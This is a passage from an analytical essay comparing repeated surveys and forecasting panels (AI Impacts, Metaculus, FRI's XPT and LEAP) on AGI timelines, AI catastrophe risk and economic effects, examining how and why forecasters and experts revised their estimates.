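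The XPT's four months of debate also suggest that forecasters in general cling to their views, the worried experts as much as the superforecasters. And the sceptics in *Conditional Trees* did say that some kinds of progress would raise their estimates. If revenue from deep learning doubled every two years until 2030, their average estimate of extinction would rise 2.5-fold. One or two people probably account for much of that rise, because the middle half of the group's answers to the 2030 questions ranged from no change to a 1.5-fold rise.

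If low estimates of risk came mainly from misjudging the speed of AI, the people who forecast AI progress most accurately should be more worried than the rest. The XPT's results up to mid-2025 showed essentially no correlation between accuracy and views on long-term risk, but the questions covered three years at most, and many had nothing to do with AI. When the 2030 questions resolve, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to check again whether people who are accurate five to eight years ahead hold systematically different views about existential risk.

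## Do other repeated surveys show the same revisions?

Two other records go back to at least 2022, and in both, forecasters came to expect advanced AI sooner. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, asked samples of machine-learning researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, keeps its AGI questions open so that users can revise their answers at any time. The researchers' risk estimates changed less consistently. The median didn't change in the year their timelines shortened most, and it doubled the year after.

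### When did machine-learning researchers expect human-level AI?

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading machine-learning venues to take its survey. The main question is when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents forecast feasibility rather than adoption, and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science. Respondents also forecast when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply.

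*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2022 and 2023 answers. AI Impacts did not publish its December 2024 survey until September 2026. The 2024 figures below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| | 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | About 700 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
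| Even chance that machines can do every task (HLMI) | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Even chance that machines can do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Median probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Each respondent gives three combinations of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a curve to each person's answers and average the curves. The dates in the table are the years in which the average reaches 50%, not the median respondent's answers.

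The HLMI date hardly moved between the 2016 survey (2061) and the 2022 survey (2060). It then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier in the next survey.

Respondents revised their forecasts for specific tasks much less. AI Impacts asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average. For 11 of the tasks, the dates moved later. The year with a 10% chance of HLMI also moved only from 2029 to 2027. Perhaps respondents had decided that less work would remain once AI could do the listed tasks, or answers to a broad question about all human work depend more on people's current mood than answers about a specific task such as folding laundry.

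Some of the task forecasts already look too slow. In 2023 the surveyed researchers thought AI would take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Less than three years later, OpenAI reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath's hardest problems. FrontierMath grades final answers rather than proofs, so the milestones differ, but the researchers probably underestimated progress in mathematics, as LEAP's panellists did.

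### How much do the dates depend on the question?

Respondents' forecasts for when machines could do every task and every occupation were 69 years apart in 2023 and 56 years apart in 2024, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ. They suggest that people may think of occupations as involving more physical work, or forget that the question is about feasibility and not adoption. Respondents also considered four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, before the question about all occupations. Only the question about tasks (HLMI) told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

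The form of the question also affects the forecasts. AI Impacts asks half of the respondents for the probability of HLMI by fixed years, and the other half for the years by which it reaches fixed probabilities. In 2023 the first group's answers implied an even chance of HLMI within 34 years, and the second group's within 17. AI Impacts gives the two forms equal weight, so this difference doesn't explain the trend. Even the first group's 34 years was shorter than the 37 years from the whole 2022 sample.

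It is hard to say whether the researchers AI Impacts surveyed expect AGI sooner than LEAP's experts. LEAP's version of AGI should be easier to reach than HLMI because it leaves out physical work, but LEAP's median expert gave 2050, eight years after the researchers' most recent HLMI date. However, LEAP asked when its panel would agree that AGI existed, and 2050 falls between the 2042 and 2098 that AI Impacts got by asking two versions of almost the same question.

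### Could a change in who answered explain the trend?

AI Impacts surveys a new sample each time, and it expanded from two publication venues in 2022 to six in 2023. Grace and colleagues checked whether the extra venues affected opinion and found no notable effect.

Other changes in the sample could also shift the combined date. In 2023, respondents who had done their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share of the sample rose by 20 percentage points from one survey to the next, the combined date would move roughly two years earlier even if nobody changed their mind. That is far too little to explain the 13-year jump, but it would explain a good part of the five-year one.

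The AI Impacts surveys also had low response rates, which fell from about 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who aren't worried about AI are less likely to open such a survey. If this bias were constant, it would make every year's risk estimate too high without creating a trend. But if unworried researchers became even less likely to answer in 2024, the median could have risen for that reason alone.

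The 2024 sample may also be biased in the other direction. Portfolio reports that it probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts uses. If those researchers expect HLMI sooner than academics do, the survey will have missed some of the shift.

So the 13-year revision is probably mostly a real change of opinion, but the five-year one is less certain. The last AI Impacts answers date from December 2024, six months before LEAP began, so they neither support nor contradict the rise in expected impact that LEAP found between 2025 and 2026.

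### Did the researchers become more worried?

The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the change look bigger than it was. People usually give round numbers, and few choose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering 10% or more rises from just under half to just over half.

In 2023, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. In 2024, the share was 51% for three wordings combined. If the comparable 2023 share was about 45%, near the middle of its range, the median doubled because about six more respondents in a hundred gave a probability of at least 10%.

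These researchers' estimates also differ from each other by far more than the median moved. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that in a December 2024 survey, apparently this one, the median estimate of the danger was 10%, with a quarter of respondents at 1% or lower and a quarter at 25% or higher.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how AI Impacts frames its question, an objection that bears on the level of these estimates. The question groups extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" and, in its general form, sets no deadline. This is much broader than extinction by 2100, to which the XPT's AI experts gave 3%, so the 10% doesn't show that machine-learning researchers are more worried than those experts were. The objection applies less to the trend, since AI Impacts has kept its questions almost unchanged.

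Another repeated question points to a modest increase in concern. AI Impacts asked what pace of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about the future. The share who chose "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. But equal shares wanted faster and slower progress (34% each), and 29% preferred the current pace.

A researcher can also give extinction a 10% chance without worrying about it every day. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question.

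### Metaculus

Metaculus users' timelines have shortened even more. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, that estimates based on tests of capability, such as Metaculus's "weak" and "strong" AGI questions, fell from about 50 years away to about five as of 2025, even for questions that include a robotics test. Language models drafted most of the report and RAND's researchers checked it, so I would treat these figures as approximate.

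The dates then stopped getting earlier. Between August 2025 and July 2026, Metaculus's date for "weakly general AI", the easier milestone, moved later, and its date for the first general AI system barely moved. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions gave August 2028 for weakly general AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. During these months, LEAP's superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040. These changes don't strictly conflict, because someone can expect AI to matter more by 2040 without expecting it to pass a particular set of tests sooner.

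Metaculus's date for the harder milestone is about 15 years earlier than the median LEAP superforecaster's date for AGI. Some of the gap comes from the definitions, since Metaculus doesn't require AI to outperform professionals in every office job or wait for a panel to agree. Metaculus also doesn't select its forecasters for accuracy or knowledge, so they differ from superforecasters and domain experts. Users choose their own questions, and people who think AGI is close may be more likely to choose questions about it.

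Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift towards earlier dates is more convincing because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power. That is reasonable, but these sources aren't fully independent, because forecasters read the same news and one another's estimates. A single event, such as the release of ChatGPT, could also have shifted all three.

### Did timelines and risk estimates move together?

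At least at first, Metaculus users raised their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe as their AI timelines shortened. The estimate more than doubled in the year to the summer of 2023.

Machine-learning researchers' timelines and risk estimates did not shift together. Between 2022 and 2023, their forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while their median risk estimate stayed at 5%. Over the next 14 months, the date moved by only five years, but the risk estimate rose. If shorter timelines were the main cause of worry, the risk estimate should have risen more when timelines shifted more. The researchers may have taken a year or more to think through what earlier AI would mean, or the rise may reflect public debate about AI risk. It could also be an accident of sampling, since each survey had different respondents.

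AI researchers' answers changed between 2022 and 2023 much as superforecasters' did between 2022 and 2026. Both groups expected advanced AI sooner than before but gave almost the same probability of disaster. So the pattern extends beyond superforecasters, whom critics accuse of clinging to low probabilities.

### Does the pace of AI progress drive economic forecasts?

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why forecasts of AI's consequences can stay the same while timelines change. The study covered economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. It surveyed each group only once, so it can't show revisions, but it separates people's beliefs about the pace of AI from their beliefs about what would follow from it.

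Respondents read versions of LEAP's slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. They gave a probability for each, then forecast the US economy with no assumption about AI and again under each scenario. Asking for probabilities directly avoids the confusion in LEAP's first wave, which asked panellists to predict how other panellists would vote. The average economist gave moderate or rapid progress a combined probability of 61.4%, leaving about 39% for slow progress. In LEAP, the average expert expected 28% of the panel to choose the slow scenario. Economists may be more sceptical than LEAP's other experts, who include computer scientists and people from industry, or the two questions may produce different answers.

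The median respondent in every group forecast annual economic growth of 2.5%, slightly above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Those who expected little change mentioned slow adoption, an ageing population and infrastructure shortages.

Even if AI progress is rapid, economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year, and the paper's summary figure for experts is around 4%. The experts expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. These changes are large, but the United States had similar growth after the Second World War.

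Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagree mostly about how much rapid AI progress would affect the economy, rather than about how likely it is. Suppose two economists both expect 2.3% growth without rapid progress and 3.5% with it, but one gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 50%. Their overall forecasts differ by about half a percentage point. If they instead agree on a 30% chance, but one expects 3% growth with rapid progress and the other expects 8%, their forecasts differ by 1.5 points. The finding goes against a view that Karger and colleagues associate with Cunningham (2025), that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

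They also found that differences between the groups were much smaller than differences within them. This contrasts with forecasts of AI catastrophe. Unlike economic growth, AI catastrophe has no historical record to forecast from.

On these figures, an economist who became certain of rapid progress would raise their growth forecast by 1 to 1.5 percentage points. That forecast would still be far below the 15% annual growth that superforecasters considered very unlikely in the survey after the XPT.

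## Did the gap between superforecasters and experts narrow?

FRI has asked superforecasters and experts at least twice about AI's impact, AGI and AI catastrophe. On all three subjects, the two groups' answers were closer in 2026 than before. But the same people have answered only one of these questions twice, and the narrowing there is small enough to be chance. On AI catastrophe by 2100, the gap shrank mainly because FRI had surveyed a different kind of expert. On some newer questions, superforecasters expected AI milestones sooner than experts did, or gave serious harm a higher probability.

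### The gap by subject

Each pair of figures gives the experts' answer first and the superforecasters' second.

| Subject | 2022 or 2025 | 2026 | Who expected more, or expected it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact by 2040 (average Richter level, same people) | 7.86 / 7.50 (2025) | 8.06 / 7.89 | Experts, then experts by less |
| Year of advanced AI (different definitions) | 2046 / 2060 (2022) | 2050 / 2047 | Experts, then superforecasters |
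| Chance of AGI by 2100 (different definitions) | 87% / 74.8% (2022) | 80% / 80% | Experts, then neither |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 (mostly different experts) | 12% / 2.13% (2022) | 5% / 2.4% | Experts, then experts by less |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% / 0.38% (2022) | Not asked | Experts |
| Driverless cars' share of US ride-hailing trips in 2030 | 20% / 8% (2025) | Not repeated | Experts |
| AI scale-up becomes three times faster by 2029 | 20% / 8% (2025) | Not repeated | Experts |
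| AI does 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | Not asked | 2030 / 2028 | Superforecasters |
| AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Not asked | 2030 / 2028 | Superforecasters |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | Not asked | 62% / 70% | Superforecasters |

On the Richter-scale question, the gap between the two groups' average forecasts fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Both groups probably raised their forecasts, but the evidence that superforecasters moved further is weaker. Their average rose 0.19 levels more than the experts' average, and combining the two groups' standard errors gives a standard error of about 0.13 for that difference. If both groups had moved by the same amount, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in six.

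Some of the convergence may also have been automatic. Superforecasters started with lower forecasts, so they probably put more probability on the bottom levels of the scale. AI's growing impact may since have ruled those levels out.

Little of the gap is left. Among everyone who answered in Wave 8, the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts gave level 8 an average probability of 35% and superforecasters 34%. For level 9, the averages were 24% and 23%. The relative difference was largest for level 10, the most extreme outcome, to which experts gave 11% and superforecasters 8.5%.

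The reversal on AGI is harder to interpret, because the 2022 dates are for a different milestone and only nine AI experts gave a date. The size of the original gap also depends on which 2022 question we use. In the survey straight after the XPT, AI experts gave AGI by 2070 a 20% chance and superforecasters gave it 13%, so the groups were already close on that measure. In 2026 the two groups' dates differ by three years, while the median expert's dates for a 25% and a 75% chance of AGI are 26 years apart.

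The experts' median forecast for AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters' in the XPT in 2022 and about twice the superforecasters' in LEAP in 2026. The XPT experts' median is still five times the LEAP superforecasters' median, so nearly all of the narrowing comes from LEAP's experts giving a lower figure than the XPT's experts did.

For catastrophe by 2030, by contrast, the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' median fell from 35 to 3, almost entirely because the superforecasters' median rose. The absolute gap shrank by only about 0.14 percentage points.

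We can only guess at the 2026 gap on extinction. If each group's ratio between its catastrophe and extinction forecasts were the same as in 2022, the extinction forecasts would be about 1.25% for experts and 0.43% for superforecasters, a threefold gap, down from eightfold in 2022. But LEAP's experts may not agree with the XPT experts about how likely a catastrophe is to end in extinction.

### How much did they disagree in 2025?

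In its first three waves, LEAP asked 339 experts and 60 superforecasters the same questions. Murphy and colleagues compared the groups on forecasts where a higher or lower number clearly meant more AI progress. They found no statistically significant difference on 69% of these forecasts. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26% and more on 4%.

The typical difference between experts and superforecasters was small. Across all these forecasts, a randomly chosen expert would have predicted faster progress than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the two groups had identical views. The figure for experts compared with members of the public was about 58%.

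A few of the gaps were much larger. Driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median expert expected that share to reach 20% by 2030, and the median superforecaster 8%. If one expert and one superforecaster were picked at random, the expert's forecast would be higher about 68% of the time. Superforecasters also expected AI to use less electricity than experts did.

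Drug discovery was the only subject on which superforecasters were more optimistic than experts. They expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in 45% of the revenue from newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%. The question counted any drug found with AI methods that became available after 2022, so a forecaster who expected most drug companies to use such tools could give a high figure without expecting a revolution in medicine.

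Experts and superforecasters disagreed in the same direction in another 2025 survey about whether AI would speed up its own development, a question that matters more for catastrophe. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) reports the forecasts, which FRI collected. The median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in "effective compute" would become three times faster by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently developers use it. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power alone was unlikely to speed up much, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about how much AI could improve the software.

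At the end of 2025 superforecasters still expected slower change than experts did, though the gaps were small. In Wave 4, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how much capacity the world's largest data centres, which had 36 gigawatts in 2024, would have by the end of 2030. The median expert said 92 gigawatts and the median superforecaster 86, but the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. Superforecasters expected three companies with five or fewer employees to be worth $10 billion each by 2033, and experts expected this by 2032. Superforecasters also expected people with up to a year's experience to make up 10% of new hires at the largest technology companies in 2040, while experts expected 7.8%. Some panellists named AI as a reason for low junior hiring, so the superforecasters' higher figure may mean they expected less disruption.

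### Is the gap large compared with disagreement inside each group?

Experts disagree with one another far more than the typical expert disagrees with the typical superforecaster. The 49% to 51% split that Murphy and colleagues calculated is one measure of this.

LEAP turned each expert's percentiles into a probability distribution and pooled the distributions. The variance of the pool is the average variance of the individual forecasts (uncertainty) plus the variance of the experts' central forecasts (disagreement). Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 10% and another's on 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. Uncertainty contributes a variance of 100, and disagreement contributes another 100 because each central forecast is 10 points from the average of 20%. LEAP found about the same even split among its experts.

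Disagreement among experts accounted for more of the variance in longer-range forecasts than in shorter-range ones. For the share of work hours that generative AI will assist, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 but 53% for 2030.

If forecasts in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, and a randomly chosen expert gives a higher forecast than a randomly chosen superforecaster 55% of the time, the experts' average is about 0.17 standard deviations higher. In a panel with equal numbers of experts and superforecasters, group membership would then explain less than 1% of the disagreement. It would explain about 10% for driverless cars, where the gap was one of the largest in 2025. These figures are rough because real forecasts don't follow bell curves so neatly, but the gap would have to be many times larger to matter as much as differences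 between individuals.

The two groups' forecasts about driverless cars overlapped. A quarter of experts forecast 10% or less for 2030, close to the median superforecaster's 8%. A quarter of superforecasters forecast 25% or more, above the median expert's 20%. Superforecasters were also divided, with disagreement among them accounting for 48% of the variance in their forecasts, compared with 47% for experts.

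An expert's profession mattered even less. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy experts in pairs, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons (7.8%). If the four groups held identical views, we would expect about 20 by chance. They conclude that the data don't support the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI progress and AI company staff are optimistic.

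They also point out that small categories make differences harder to detect. But the precision of a comparison depends mostly on the smaller group, so comparing 76 industry staff with 76 computer scientists is only slightly less precise than comparing 339 experts with 60 superforecasters. Superforecasters differed significantly from experts on about 30% of forecasts, four times the rate at which two categories of expert differed from each other. So there was a small but real difference between superforecasters and experts in 2025.

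Estimates of catastrophe risk vary even more. Among the machine-learning researchers surveyed in December 2024, the most worried quarter gave estimates at least 25 times those of the least worried quarter, while LEAP's median expert and median superforecaster differ by a factor of two.

### Did superforecasters learn from events?

The simplest explanation for the narrowing is that superforecasters, who had underestimated AI progress by more than the experts had, corrected their views more.

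If this is right, the groups should have converged much more on subjects where forecasters have seen how their predictions turned out, such as what AI can do, than on subjects where they haven't. The data fit this fairly well. Superforecasters now expect about as much from AI in the near term as experts do, but their estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2100 has barely moved.

The timing fits less well. By the summer of 2025, GPT-4 was more than two years old and superforecasters had seen AI pass many of their 2022 forecasts. Yet they expected less progress than experts on a quarter of LEAP's questions, and FRI saw the same tendency in December. Their earlier dates appear only in forecasts published from February 2026 onwards. They may have changed their minds quickly that winter, but FRI was also asking about different things by then.

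Some of the apparent reversals may be noise. In 2025, most differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so either group could come out slightly ahead by chance. FRI's summaries for 2026 don't report significance tests for the dates of 8-hour tasks or AGI, or for the harm event. The groups' medians were almost identical for the longest software task AI would manage by the end of 2026, which is the closest thing to a direct test of near-term expectations.

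Superforecasters also had an advantage in predicting ForecastBench results, because they know better than most AI researchers how hard forecasting questions are and how a lucky entry could win. Their earlier date also looks like the better forecast, since AI systems had roughly caught up with superforecasters by July 2026. In September, AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But superforecasters could have given the earlier date without changing their minds about AI in general.

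Superforecasters and experts agreed on many 2026 questions. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute found that they agreed about how likely governments were to restrict an AI release by 2030. They also agreed about how many of the largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040 when they weren't asked to assume a particular pace of AI progress. In Wave 10, both groups estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid.

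Superforecasters and experts differed more on how much the pace of AI progress matters. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups expected fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria if AI progress is rapid, but superforecasters expected a smaller difference between rapid and slow progress. A superforecaster and an expert who agree about how fast AI will improve could therefore still disagree about how much good it will do.

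### Who counts as an expert?

The narrowing on catastrophe by 2100 depends mostly on whom FRI recruited. Among the XPT's experts on all subjects, not just AI, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 9% and 11% of superforecasters.

LEAP recruited its experts mostly for their prominence. About 28% of those who took part had ties to effective altruism, under a broad definition that included anyone whose employer had ever had funding ties to the movement and anyone whose work focused on AI safety. FRI then weighted the answers so that people with such ties made up about 12% of the experts.

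A group's share of the sample can have a large effect on the median. Suppose everyone with ties to effective altruism gives a higher probability of catastrophe than the median. If they are 42% of the sample, the median falls at the 86th percentile of the others' answers, because every answer below the median comes from the other 58% (50 divided by 58). If they are 12%, it falls at the 57th percentile. The median could therefore be much lower in the second case even if nobody changed their opinion. Some people with ties to the movement aren't especially worried about AI, so the real effect must be smaller.

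Giving this group less weight made little difference to the results of LEAP's first three waves, but those waves included no question about catastrophe. People can agree about benchmark scores and driverless cars while disagreeing about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, as the XPT's participants did.

LEAP selected its experts mostly for prominence, whereas the earlier group was selected partly for its interest in existential risk. We would expect a lower median from that change alone. But this doesn't prove that LEAP's experts are less worried because fewer of them come from effective altruism, since LEAP's lack of team debates could also have mattered.

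### Are the most worried experts of 2023 on the panel?

FRI picked the concerned participants in its 2023 debate for their high estimates of the risk, but LEAP has no group chosen this way.

It does include people with similar backgrounds. If the 28% with ties to effective altruism applies to all 339 experts, about 95 have such ties. The policy researchers include staff from the Future of Life Institute, GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which all work on the risks of advanced AI, but also from Brookings, AI Now and the Abundance Institute. Many of the 95 may have only a loose connection to effective altruism.

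The median LEAP expert was clearly closer to the sceptics than to the concerned participants. The concerned participants gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, and the sceptics gave 1%. The median LEAP expert gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the probability of the worse event can't be higher than that. Even assuming rapid AI progress, this expert's estimate for the milder event was only 10%.

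Dozens of experts on the panel could still be as worried as the concerned participants were. A median wouldn't reveal them, because it doesn't change if the people above it raise their estimates from 10% to 50%. FRI's summary of Wave 9 gives the experts' median probabilities of AI catastrophe, but not the range of their answers or separate figures for people who work on AI safety.
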